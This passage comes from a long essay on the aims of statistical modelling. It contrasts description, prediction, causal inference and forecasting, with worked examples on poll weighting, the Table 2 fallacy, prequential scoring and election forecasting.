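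Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem either. Predictions of 25% for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones would do well on new patients at the same hospital, because the association is real. But the held-out records don't include what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. Hernán and colleagues let their students compete to build the best predictive model, but they can't hold a similar contest for causal estimates, because often nobody can tell from the data which estimate is closest to the truth. Even *Everything Is Prediction*, which treats prediction as the basis of statistical inference, accepts that no amount of predictive accuracy turns p(y | x) into p(y | do(x)) without further assumptions. It gives the example of a variable that is a consequence of the outcome, which improves the model's predictions but makes the causal estimate wrong.

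### Reading a whole table of coefficients as effects

The Table 2 fallacy is named after the table where medical papers often print their coefficients. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) show how it arises by imagining a study that adjusts for smoking and age to test whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They suppose that smoking and age affect both the chance of infection and the risk of stroke, and that age also affects smoking.

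If there are no other confounders, the coefficient on HIV is the total effect of infection. The coefficient on smoking is only a "direct effect", because the regression holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. Similarly, the coefficient on age leaves out any effect age has through smoking and HIV.

Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor that affects smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid because adjusting for smoking blocks the path through the new factor, but the smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is also biased. Age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so comparing people who smoke the same amount creates an association between them. The table would still present all three coefficients in the same format.

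The same thing happens with the hospital's data. A linear regression of death on the drug and severity gives a coefficient of −7.5 percentage points for the drug, which is its average effect, and +27.5 for severity. But severe patients die only 23 points more often than mild ones, 32% against 9%, because more of them get the drug. Someone who used the severity coefficient to estimate how many deaths the hospital would avoid by preventing severe illness, with its prescribing habits unchanged, would get too high a figure.

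Researchers disagree about whether to report the coefficients for adjustment variables. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, advises that they are not worth reporting. In *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) think tables of many coefficients can be useful when a disease is new, as in early studies of severe COVID-19, provided that researchers present them as associations and don't call anything "protective". This seems reasonable, since the fallacy lies in the interpretation, but it relies on readers noticing the wording.

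### Description, prediction and counterfactual prediction

Hernán and colleagues divide data science into three tasks, which they illustrate with questions about strokes. A descriptive study might sort women aged 60 to 80 who have had a stroke into groups with similar characteristics. A predictive study might estimate a woman's chance of having a stroke next year. The third task, "counterfactual prediction", is predicting what the world would be like if something had been different. It includes causal inference, such as estimating whether starting a statin would lower women's average risk of stroke.

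They distinguish the tasks by the knowledge each requires. For prediction, people choose the inputs and the outcome and find suitable data, and an algorithm can then do the rest, including measuring its own accuracy. Causal inference also requires knowledge of how the system works, to decide what to adjust for and to justify a causal reading of the result. They make an exception for systems with known rules. An algorithm that plays Go can predict the result of a move it never made, because it has the rules and can play any number of games. Medicine has no comparable set of rules for how a drug dose affects survival.

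Hernán and colleagues avoid Shmueli's word "explanation" for the causal task, because a trial can measure an effect that nobody can explain. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur go further in their rejoinder, saying that why an effect occurs is outside the scope of statistical studies. Their position weakens the link between Parzen's idea of science and the methods of potential outcomes and causal diagrams. These methods help the hospital decide whether to use the drug, but finding out how it works may take laboratory research and theory.

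### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions require only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) begin *Prediction Policy Problems* with two people. One faces a drought and is considering paying for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, so he only needs to know how likely it is to rain.

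They express the difference with a payoff π that depends on an action X₀ and an outcome Y. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the action's direct benefit, which depends on the value of Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second is the benefit from changing Y, which requires estimating the action's causal effect on Y. The second term is zero for carrying an umbrella, because an umbrella has no effect on rain. For a rain dance, the first term is zero, since the only possible benefit is the rain it brings. Many decisions involve both terms.

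Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is only worthwhile for patients who live long enough to benefit. They took 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, built a model from 65,395 of them using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of all the patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in that period according to the paper's table, but 56% according to its text. In a simulation, they reassigned operations from the riskiest 10% to eligible patients with a middling risk. Nationally, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but 38,533 people who would have survived the year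 would have to wait for surgery.

This is a good counterexample to the claim by Hernán and colleagues that predictive algorithms "cannot help us make the decision". But it assumes a good deal of causal knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the benefits of surgery as already known, and they leave out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused them. They also check whether the riskiest patients might have had the most to gain, and find no sign of it in earlier treatment for joint pain. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is likewise a pure prediction problem because people already know that umbrellas keep off the rain.

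A prediction is less useful when people don't know what effect their available actions would have. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* criticizes the clean division between prediction and causal problems for leaving out the step from predicting to intervening. A school that knows which pupils are likely to fail still has to find something that helps them. Acting on a prediction can also cause harm that accuracy statistics don't show. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who are predicted to do poorly, and those patients die for lack of it, the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines such cases and argues for judging these models by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes.

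In their commentary *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) respond to an article which claimed that any prediction model without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. They call this overstated because such models are meant to estimate a patient's probability of an outcome, not to show what would change it. That defence works best where doctors already know what to do for patients at each level of risk.

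### Stating the aim before fitting the model

Recent reviews suggest that researchers often give causal advice based on models they built for prediction. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and judged that 32 conflated prediction and causality. Of the 30 with a predictive question or method, 19 proposed interventions on the predictors. Of the seven with a causal question or method, six committed the Table 2 fallacy. The review covers a narrow topic, and its counts depend on the reviewers' judgment because the research question was unclear in 17 of the studies. The paper also describes the harm done by a similar mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people misread predictive estimates as evidence that smoking protected against infection. This led to fruitless research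 on nicotine and may have led some people to smoke more.

Carlin and Moreno-Betancur's rule of defining the estimand first is meant to prevent this. Before choosing a method, they also want researchers to ask whether they could learn that quantity from their data, and under what assumptions. Their rejoinder insists that the labels descriptive, predictive and causal apply to questions, not regressions. They choose the label by asking how people will use the answer.

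Carlin argues that the search for "independent predictors" of a disease fails at the first step, which is defining them. Researchers usually look for them by checking which variables are statistically significant in a regression, so whether a variable counts as one depends on the sample size and the other variables in the model. He discusses amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease in which older patients more often have early symptoms in speech and swallowing. One author wanted to confirm that these symptoms predict a worse outcome "over and above age". Carlin replies that the result would depend on many choices about how to model age and the outcome. He would test whether the symptoms help prediction by comparing the accuracy of a model with and without them. Researchers who want to know what an intervention would change have to specify the intervention.

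Sauerbrei and colleagues doubt that three categories are enough. Early in a field's development, researchers may only want to know which of many factors deserve attention. A causal study may also contain a predictive model, such as one that estimates each patient's chance of receiving a treatment so that researchers can balance the groups they compare. This second case fits easily into the three categories, because the model is a step towards answering a causal question. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur accept that one kind of question falls between two categories. This is "prediction under intervention", or predicting what would happen to a particular person under a particular treatment. They regard it as essentially causal, but would judge the methods by how well they predict.

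## The case for description as an aim in its own right

In a 1977 passage that Shmueli quotes, the statisticians Kendall and Stuart wrote that statistics "deals with the properties of populations". In their example, a statistician studying a population of men wants to know how many have brown eyes and how many are forgers, not which ones. Once she has the right numbers she has a result, even if she cannot explain why men turn to forgery or predict who will do it next.

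Shmueli lists Kendall and Stuart among the statisticians who consider prediction unacademic. But their example about forgers excludes only an interest in individuals. The number of forgers next year would also be a property of a population, so the example does not rule out forecasting totals. Shmueli also cites Herbert Simon, who said that basic science has two aims, describing the world and explaining it.

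Many social scientists rank description lower. In *Mere Description*, which takes its title from the usual put-down, the political scientist Gerring (2012) charts the decline of descriptive work in his field over the past century. He argues that researchers should treat description as an independent task and not "merely as a handmaiden of causal theories". He writes that it underlies all causal analysis and makes up our factual knowledge of the world. Description can also be difficult. Deciding whether a country has a majoritarian electoral system is fairly easy, but deciding whether it is a democracy is much harder, because researchers first have to agree on what counts as one.

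### What a descriptive study must fix

Epidemiologists have worked out in some detail what a descriptive question should contain. In *A Framework for Descriptive Epidemiology*, Lesko, Fox and Edwards (2022) ask researchers to state the target population, including the place and date, the outcome, and the measure that will summarize it. The measure might be prevalence, the share of people who have a condition at a given time, or incidence, which counts new cases. They also ask researchers to say in advance what role any other variable will play. Their example question is what share of people with HIV in the United States who had been linked to care had a suppressed virus on December 31, 2019. That share would almost certainly be lower if the population also included people who had never reached a clinic.

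Naming a target population also distinguishes a descriptive study from the table of participants' ages and illnesses near the start of most medical papers. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur point out that this table describes only the people who took part, so it involves no inference about anyone else.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. *Descriptive social epidemiology* (Dashti and Moreno-Betancur, 2025) discusses a study in which Eisenberg-Guyot and Renson compared causes of death across social classes, using a US health survey linked to death records. People outside the labour force had a lower risk of dying of Alzheimer's disease than owners of incorporated businesses. Eisenberg-Guyot and Renson suspected this was because more people outside the labour force had died of something else first.

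An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 1,000 poorer people, 300 die of other causes during the study and 70 of the remaining 700 die of Alzheimer's. Of 1,000 richer people, 100 die of other causes and 81 of the remaining 900 die of Alzheimer's. The risk of dying of Alzheimer's is 7% for the poorer group and 8.1% for the richer one. Among those who did not die of other causes, it is 10% for the poorer group and 9% for the richer one.

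All four percentages are correct. Dashti and Moreno-Betancur think the comparison of whole groups was probably the right one for this study, provided that researchers also look at deaths from other causes. They distrust the comparison of survivors, partly because nobody can identify the survivors at the start. It can also mislead if, for instance, smoking kills many poorer people early, so that those who remain include unusually few smokers. A third measure gives the risk only for an imaginary world in which nobody could die of anything else.

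### Weighting a poll

A pollster wants to know what share of a country's adults support a candidate today. Half the adults are older and half are younger, but older people are more willing to answer and make up 700 of her 1,000 respondents. Forty percent of the older respondents and 60% of the younger ones support the candidate, which comes to 280 plus 180 people, or 46% of the sample.

This figure describes the respondents accurately, but the population has a different mix of ages. To correct for this, the pollster weights each group by its share of the population:

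p̂ = Σ W_g p_g = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%,

where W_g is the share of adults in group g and p_g is the support among respondents in that group. In effect, each older respondent counts as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 of a person, and each younger one as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

If respondents are otherwise like a random sample of their age group, the standard error of the weighted figure is

√(Σ W_g² p_g(1 − p_g)/n_g) ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

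where n_g is the number of respondents in the group. Pollsters usually report a margin of error of about two standard errors, which here is 3.3 points. The same calculation for a simple random sample would give the unweighted 46% a slightly smaller margin, 3.1 points, even though it is the wrong answer for the population. With 100,000 respondents in the same proportions, the unweighted figure would still be 46%, now with a margin of only 0.3. The margin of error covers sampling error, the luck of who happened to be picked, and as Bloomberg Politics puts it, this "only begins to capture" a poll's uncertainty.

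### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

One such error is poor coverage. If the pollster draws her sample from a list of telephone numbers, people without telephones have no chance of being in it. Another is non-response. Without weighting, the bias from non-response is

(share who don't respond) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average).

*Just a Difficult Election to Poll* (2020) reviews earlier research and reports that polls with low response rates are not more biased overall, whereas self-selected samples often are. This is partly because the bias depends on how much those who answer differ from those who don't, as well as on how many refuse. A poll that 90% of people refuse to answer is off by only 0.9 points if the two groups differ by 1 point, but a poll that half refuse is off by 5 points if they differ by 10.

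Weighting by age removes only the bias that comes from age. It assumes that, within each age group, the people who answered are like those who did not. If the candidate's younger supporters were especially keen to take part, and true support among younger adults was 50%, the correct figure for the population would be 45%. The 1,000 answers would not reveal this. Pollsters also have to know which characteristics to weight by. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) found that many polls in the 2016 US presidential election included too many college graduates and did not correct for it. In key states graduates were more likely to support Hillary Clinton, so those polls overstated her support.

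Measurement error can be larger than any of these. Suppose 2% of a population has an infection, and researchers use a test that detects 90% of infections but gives a positive result for 5% of uninfected people. Then 1.8% of the population test positive correctly and 4.9% test positive by mistake, for a total of 6.7%. Testing more people would only make the estimate of 6.7% more precise. Researchers who know the test's error rates can calculate the true 2% from the 6.7%.

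A correct summary can also hide variation that matters. The 50% in the poll would be the same in a country where older and younger people were each evenly split. Dashti and Moreno-Betancur similarly criticize the study of social class for pooling people aged 18 to 64, who were followed for up to 34 years. A single 34-year risk of death means little for a group that includes both 18-year-olds and 64-year-olds, so they suggest reporting age groups separately. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* cites COVID-19 death rates broken down by age, ethnicity and other characteristics, which helped policymakers decide where to send scarce vaccines.

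Shmueli's test of a descriptive model is that it should fit well and keep fitting in the population, but a low R² does not always make a description poor. In the poll's population, age therefore accounts for only 4% of the variation in individual support, because most of the disagreement is between people of the same age. A model based on age still gives the exact level of support in each age group, which is all a description of the two groups has to do. A poor fit matters when the model gets the averages wrong, for example if support rises with age and then falls but the model is a straight line.

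### How adjustment can spoil a description

Weighting improved the poll because it made the sample resemble the actual population. Researchers often use the same arithmetic to compare groups as if they were alike in age or some other respect, but the results can then describe a population that does not exist.

Dashti and Moreno-Betancur give the example of deaths in road accidents, which are more common among younger people. Suppose the yearly rate is 20 per 100,000 for younger people and 10 for older people, whatever their class. If 70% of a disadvantaged group is young, its rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17. An advantaged group of the same size that is 30% young has a rate of 13. Adjusting both groups to their combined age mix gives each a rate of 15. The adjusted figures correctly show that people of the same age face the same risk. But they are wrong as a description of who dies on the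 roads, because the disadvantaged group loses four more people per 100,000 each year.

Researchers adjust for other variables out of habit, partly to remove confounding, which is a problem only for causal questions. The primer *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* quotes Hernán's remark that no association is "spurious" unless someone wants to interpret it causally. In *Let the question determine the methods*, Conroy and Murray (2020) discuss a 2017 study of whether frozen shoulder and cancer diagnoses are associated. Critics on Twitter complained that the study had not controlled for confounding. Conroy and Murray reply that such adjustment is often unnecessary for a descriptive question and can do harm.

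*The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review that focuses on California, found that 18 of 65 studies of unequal exposure to air pollution interpreted the coefficients of other variables, such as socioeconomic status, as well as those of race and ethnicity. The review discourages any adjustment in such studies because they are supposed to describe the world as it is.

That rule is probably too strict. Lesko and colleagues allow researchers to standardize over a variable if they say so beforehand. Dashti and Moreno-Betancur accept two reasons for adjusting, which are to correct for how people entered the sample, as in the poll, and to set aside differences between groups that researchers consider fair. Deciding which differences are fair is a value judgment that researchers should state openly. A health ministry might want to know whether one region has more deaths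 than another only because its people are older. It would also need the unadjusted rates to decide how many hospital beds each region requires.

### From opinion to votes

The pollster's 50% describes all adults on the day of the poll, but only voters decide an election. If she expects older people to cast 60% of the votes, and nobody to change their mind, her forecast is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48%. This is the third figure she has calculated from the same 1,000 answers, and the only one that predicts the election result.

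| Group the figure refers to | Share who are older | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 respondents | 70% | 46% |
| All adults on the day of the poll | 50% | 50% |
| People expected to vote | 60% | 48% |

Kenett, Pfeffermann and Steinberg (2018), in *Election polls*, call the difference between reflecting public sentiment and predicting an election "subtle, but important". They write that surveys have mostly aimed to reflect sentiment, and they treat predictive models built on survey data as relatively new. The public tends to judge both by the election result, which can be a poor test of a description. If the candidate wins exactly 48% of the vote, the correct description and the unweighted figure will each look wrong by two points.

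Forecasting turnout leaves a lot to the pollster's judgment. In September 2016, Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* gave four groups of pollsters the raw data from one Florida poll. Their results ranged from Clinton ahead by 4 points to Donald Trump ahead by 1, and HuffPost attributed the spread to differences in how they identified likely voters. Gelman (2016) explains in *Trump +1 in Florida* that his group weighted the respondents to match the electorate it expected, based on Florida's voters in 2012 and the changes it anticipated since then. A census could not have supplied those weights because the November electorate did not exist yet.

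People also change their minds. According to AAPOR, about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week of the 2016 campaign, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. If they had split evenly, his margin would have been almost 4 points lower in Wisconsin and about 2 points lower in Florida and Pennsylvania. A poll taken two weeks earlier could have described opinion perfectly and still missed this shift. The surplus of college graduates, by contrast, made the polls wrong even about opinion on the day they were taken.

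### Whether a description needs a later use

People who hold that all modelling should serve forecasts can object that nobody describes a population for its own sake. Governments count people to plan schools and pensions, and health agencies count deaths to prevent more of them. The intended use also shapes the description. *Description as Choice*, an essay by the economist Amartya Sen that Gerring cites, argues that describing anything means selecting some of the many true statements one could make about it. Usefulness for future decisions is an obvious basis for selecting.

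The accuracy of a description doesn't depend on its purpose, although the objection is right about why most descriptions get funded and how people choose what to count and how precisely. If 1,204 people died in a city last year and the register lists 1,150, the register omits 54 deaths. It would be just as wrong if the city never used it, or if next year's deaths happened to match a forecast based on it. Likewise, a census is right or wrong about the day it was taken, even if half the population moves away the following week.

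Polls are a less clear case of description than a full count, because the pollster has to infer what millions of people who were never asked would have said. That inference is a prediction in the broad sense, but it isn't a forecast, because those people already hold their opinions. The pollster has to assume that the people who answered resemble others of their age, but doesn't have to assume anything about who will vote or what will happen before election day.

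## The case for forecasting as the ultimate aim

Many statisticians see prediction, in a broad sense that includes a pollster's inference about people she never asked, as the main purpose of their subject. A few go further and say the purpose is to forecast. That claim is harder to defend, because most arguments for prediction apply just as well to inferences about the past.

### Three claims about prediction

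The mildest claim is that observable quantities matter more than parameters, the unknown constants in a model, such as the β coefficients in the coin equation. The American statistician Seymour Geisser wrote in 1975 that predicting observables was much more relevant than estimating parameters, which he called "artificial constructs". *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) associates the same emphasis with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On this view, a coin dealer should want a range of likely prices, and the coefficients are only a step towards it. She can also predict the price of a coin that has already sold, as long as she doesn't know what it sold for.

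The British statistician Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, went further and proposed judging a statistical method by how well it forecasts. The method would be used to make a series of forecasts, each based only on the data before it.

The strongest claim is that forecasting is the goal even when the immediate task is another kind of prediction. *Prospective Learning*, by a group of machine learning researchers called the Future Learning Collective (2022), states this claim most clearly. It begins "All learning is for the future" and describes making "predictions for the foreseeable future" as the "eventual goal of machine learning".

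Their subject is machine learning, not censuses or drug trials. Fong, Holmes and Walker attribute to Dawid the broader view that forecasting is the main task of statistics. That view still allows for other tasks. Shmueli quotes two remarks about prediction, neither of which mentions the future. W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on industrial quality, said that "the only useful function of a statistician is to make predictions". Hirotugu Akaike, who devised a widely used criterion for choosing between models, thought the predictive point of view explained "the basic activity of statistical analysis".

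In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, the economist Friedman (1966) writes that the "ultimate goal" of a science is to produce theories that predict "phenomena not yet observed". He says explicitly that these predictions "need not be forecasts of future events", which rules out the strongest claim for forecasting. For example, a theory might imply that something happened in 1906, and a search of the records could confirm it. *Predictive economics* credits the success of machine learning with reviving Friedman's view that predictive accuracy is the main test of a model.

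The claim that all modelling should serve forecasting is partly a reconstruction, because it extends the Collective's view of learning to the rest of statistics. The best support for it is that people need predictions in order to act, a point Deming also made.

### Observables and parameters

*Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction* (Leo, 2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, argues that researchers can restate every problem of statistical inference, including hypothesis tests and treatment effects, as a prediction problem. Leo would teach students to aim for a distribution of the data they might observe and to treat parameter estimates as an intermediate step.

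The hospital drug lowers the death rate from 25% to 17.5% on average. Even if doctors knew those figures exactly, and compared a ward of 100 patients who all got the drug with a similar ward where nobody did, the treated ward would have at least as many deaths about one time in ten, by chance. A doctor who hears only about the average effect may therefore expect too much from her own ward.

In a comment on the post, Gelman links Leo's argument to the statistician Donald Rubin's idea that all inference is about missing data. In a survey, the missing data are the answers of people outside the sample. In a causal study, they are the outcomes people would have had under the treatment they didn't get. The missing data lie in the future only when the task is to forecast. So even if Leo's argument shows that everything is prediction, some of that prediction isn't forecasting.

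Another reader objects that sometimes people do want the parameter. To find out how many bacteria a test tube contained, biologists can dilute the sample tenfold several times, spread some of it on a plate and count what grows. If they dilute it four times and count 37, they estimate that the tube contained 370,000, and they aren't interested in the count on the next plate. A third reader replies that someone could have counted the original bacteria in other ways, so it makes sense to call the estimate a prediction. That is fair, although it is a prediction about the past.

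Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, gives an example in which the parameters can never be learned from the data, yet the forecasts become accurate. All the observations share an unknown shift, much like readings from a bathroom scale with a fixed error. If a woman weighs 70 kg and the scale reads 2 kg too high, her readings will average about 72 kg. She can forecast the next reading very well, but she can't learn her true weight from the readings, however many she takes.

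Whether this matters depends on which reading she wants to predict. The forecast of 72 is right for this scale but wrong for an accurate one at a clinic. Gelman argues more generally that even people who care only about prediction have reason to be interested in parameters, because parameters can carry over to new settings in a way that purely predictive patterns cannot.

### Scoring forecasts one at a time

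Dawid named his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster gives a probability for the first observation, sees what happens, uses the result to give a probability for the second, and so on. His earlier paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* points out that weather forecasters work this way, making forecasts as the year goes on rather than all at once at the start.

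To compare forecasters, we need a way to score them. The logarithmic score for one forecast is

−log p,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain of the right outcome scores 0, and one who called the actual outcome impossible gets an infinite penalty. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.61 if she says so and 0.76 if she exaggerates to 90%.

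Suppose the observations are 1, 1, 0, 1. One forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which sets the chance that the next observation is a one at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s ones in n observations. The other assumes a fair coin and always gives a chance of 1/2.

| Observation | Laplace's chance of a one | Laplace's probability for what happened | Laplace's score | Fair coin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
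| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| Total | | | 2.996 | 2.773 |

The fair coin scores slightly better, because Laplace's rule gave the zero a probability of only 1/4 after two ones. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 0.05 for Laplace's rule and 0.0625 for the fair coin.

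The 0.05 is a familiar quantity in Bayesian statistics. Let θ be the unknown long-run share of ones, and suppose that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. The probability of the whole sequence, averaged over those values, is

∫₀¹ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/20 = 0.05.

Bayesians call this the marginal likelihood and often use it to choose between models. It equals the product of the forecasts because the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first member, times that of the second given the first, and so on. So a Bayesian who chooses the model with the higher marginal likelihood is choosing the one with the better record of forecasts. That record includes early forecasts based on very little data, so the starting assumptions about θ can affect the choice.

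Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), turn the comparison into a bet. A gambler who believes in the fair coin bets £1 against Laplace's rule at the odds the rule implies. Each outcome multiplies her money by the ratio of her probability for it to Laplace's. She has £1 after the first observation, 75p after the second, £1.50 after the third, which is the zero, and £1.25 after the fourth. Her final sum is the fair coin's probability for the whole sequence, 0.0625, divided by Laplace's, 0.05. If her winnings grew without limit, she would have shown that Laplace's rule was the worse forecaster, but a profit of 25p is very weak evidence. If the sequence continued to 40 observations and three-quarters were still ones, she would lose nearly everything, because Laplace's rule would then give the sequence about 32 times the probability that the fair coin does.

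Dawid and Vovk also ask for calibration, which means that forecast probabilities should match how often things happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster says 30%. Calibration alone is a weak test, because where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day would pass. A second forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones would also pass, but the logarithmic score favours the second.

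Dawid's weak prequential principle requires that any assessment depend only on the forecasts actually issued and on what then happened. This excludes many ordinary significance tests, because their results depend on what the forecaster would have said if the data had been different. Forecasters also get no credit for having a good theory. In his slides, Dawid describes the forecasting system as a "black box" and expresses no interest in the "truth" or "beauty" of the theory behind it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he concedes that his principle is "rather vague", but he still wants statisticians to make statements that others can test, "and that means we have to talk about observables".

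Dawid's method doesn't require the observations to lie in the future, or even to have an order. *Prequential Analysis* recommends it over cross-validation for unordered data too. Cross-validation never uses a case to predict itself, but it may use one case to predict another and the second to predict the first, which Dawid says can make the results too optimistic. A researcher who shuffled the coin auctions and predicted each price from those earlier in the shuffled list would be following his method, even though the "next" price might come from an earlier auction. So one can accept his way of judging methods without agreeing that the aim is to forecast.

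### Bayesian inference built from forecasts

Bayesians usually start with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of a parameter is before they see the data, and update it to a posterior. Fong, Holmes and Walker instead start with a rule for forecasting the next observation and derive the uncertainty about the parameter from that rule.

In the example, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 2/3 that the fifth observation is a one. A computer can draw a fifth observation with that probability, update the rule, draw a sixth, and continue for thousands more. The share of ones will settle to some value. Repeating the simulation gives a different value each time, and the spread of these values measures how uncertain we should be about θ. They average 2/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. With Laplace's rule, their distribution is exactly the posterior that the usual Bayesian calculation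 gives.

The method works only if the simulated data do not push the forecasts in a predictable direction. If the fifth observation is a one, the next forecast rises from 2/3 to 5/7, and if it is a zero, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average forecast is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, which is where the name "martingale posterior" comes from.

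This gives de Finetti's and Geisser's view a precise form, in which not knowing a parameter amounts to not having seen the rest of the data. But the calculation is the same whether the rest of the data is next year's patients or the people a pollster didn't reach today.

Others have continued in this direction. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) uses the scores of successive forecasts to weight the parameter values. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) discusses a method that puts a range around each prediction. The ranges contain the true value as often as they should, provided the order of the cases makes no difference. The paper also notes that Dawid's approach is limited because a well-calibrated series of forecasts need not come from any single coherent probability model.

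### From past accuracy to future use

The argument for putting forecasting first is that people build a model from past cases but use it on cases that arise later. They already know the outcomes of the past cases, so getting those right is of no direct use to them. A model's accuracy on past cases therefore matters mainly as evidence of how accurate it will be on future ones.

People who test models on past data often take for granted that the purpose is to judge how well the models will perform in future. Dawid's slides give the "basic idea" of his method as using past predictive performance to assess future performance. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of language models in economic forecasting, gives much the same main goal for measuring accuracy on past data, but warns that the measurement may still not reflect how good the model will be in future.

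The Future Learning Collective gives an example of what can go wrong when a learner considers only the past. The task is to sort points into two classes. At first, points scattered around (1, 1) belong to one class and points scattered around (−1, −1) to the other, but the labels swap every 500 steps. The two groups overlap, so the best possible rule gets about 92% of points right before a swap. After the swap, the same rule gets about 92% wrong, so in the long run it does no better than guessing. A learner that noticed the pattern could keep two rules and alternate between them. The Collective tried two standard algorithms, and neither learned to anticipate the swaps.

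If the task never changes, the Collective's version of learning reduces to the usual one. In that sense forecasting is the more general problem, but that doesn't mean it is the one people need to solve.

The weak point in the argument is the move from future cases to future outcomes. A diagnostic model built today may be used next year on a child with a blocked bowel, but it will still be predicting what is wrong with the child at that time, not what will happen later. The hospital does make a forecast when it decides to rely on the model, because it assumes that the model will be accurate for next year's patients. Anyone who puts a model into regular use makes the same kind of forecast, even if the model itself makes none.

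The difference also affects which data a researcher may use, since a forecaster cannot use figures from the period she is predicting. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) treats forecasting as a separate goal from predicting across places or people at one time, and recommends that researchers state at the outset which they are pursuing.

In *Limits to prediction*, their notes for a Princeton course, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) count only tasks about future events as "true prediction problems", which excludes recognizing objects in photographs. This definition narrows the meaning of "prediction" but does not rank forecasting against other aims. They also warn that researchers often treat a problem as one of prediction when it would be better to explain something or change it.

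### Accuracy before understanding

Some people who care about explanation still think researchers should pursue prediction first. In his 2001 paper, Breiman advised researchers to aim for predictive accuracy and then try to understand why the model works. He argued that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly. He judged accuracy on test data, which could come from the same period as the data used to build the model, so his advice favours prediction in general rather than forecasting in particular.

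Northcott (2017) argues in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* that scientists who build theories in the hope of explaining things they can't predict usually end up neither explaining nor predicting them. Without empirical success, he says, they have no grounds for thinking they have found the real causes.

| | Explains | Doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts well | Newton's account of a falling cannonball | Combining polls; weather forecasting |
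| Predicts badly | None | Models of elections based on the economy and similar factors |

His election example is the 2012 US presidential race, which produced thousands of polls. Some of the forecasters who combined them called every state correctly and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national share. Combining polls could not explain why people preferred Obama. Political scientists have tried to explain such preferences with "fundamentals" such as economic growth and whether a candidate is already in office. By one estimate, the best of these models are off by 2 to 3 points on average for the governing party's share of the vote, and so by about 5 for the gap between the candidates.

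Northcott does not accept that the fundamentals models at least identify some causes of election results. One model uses growth in GDP and the president's approval rating, another uses growth in income and the number of soldiers killed abroad, and they predict about equally well. Fewer than 20 elections have good enough data, which is too few to choose between the models, and nobody can rerun an election with only the economy changed.

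His other example is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose forecasters put accuracy ahead of theory. When they represented the height of mountains more realistically, their simulations of winter winds became less accurate, so they doubled the height. They also left out a theoretically recommended link between ocean and atmosphere because including it made the results slightly worse. By 2012, seven-day forecasts were as reliable as three-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier.

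It's a stretch to call the weather models purely predictive, since their core is still the physics of moving air. They are better evidence that forecasters should use data to settle the details that theory leaves open. The election example is more convincing, but only because nobody can test the causes separately. Where researchers can run experiments, they can establish a cause even if they predict individual outcomes poorly. A perfect trial of the hospital drug would show that it saves lives even though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who dies.

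Northcott accepts that success in an experiment elsewhere, or evidence that turns up after the event, can justify an explanation. If a tennis player wins because her opponent got injured halfway through, she can explain the win without having predicted it. These concessions make his argument easier to accept, but they mean that forecasting is only one of several ways to justify an explanation.

### Causal claims as predictions

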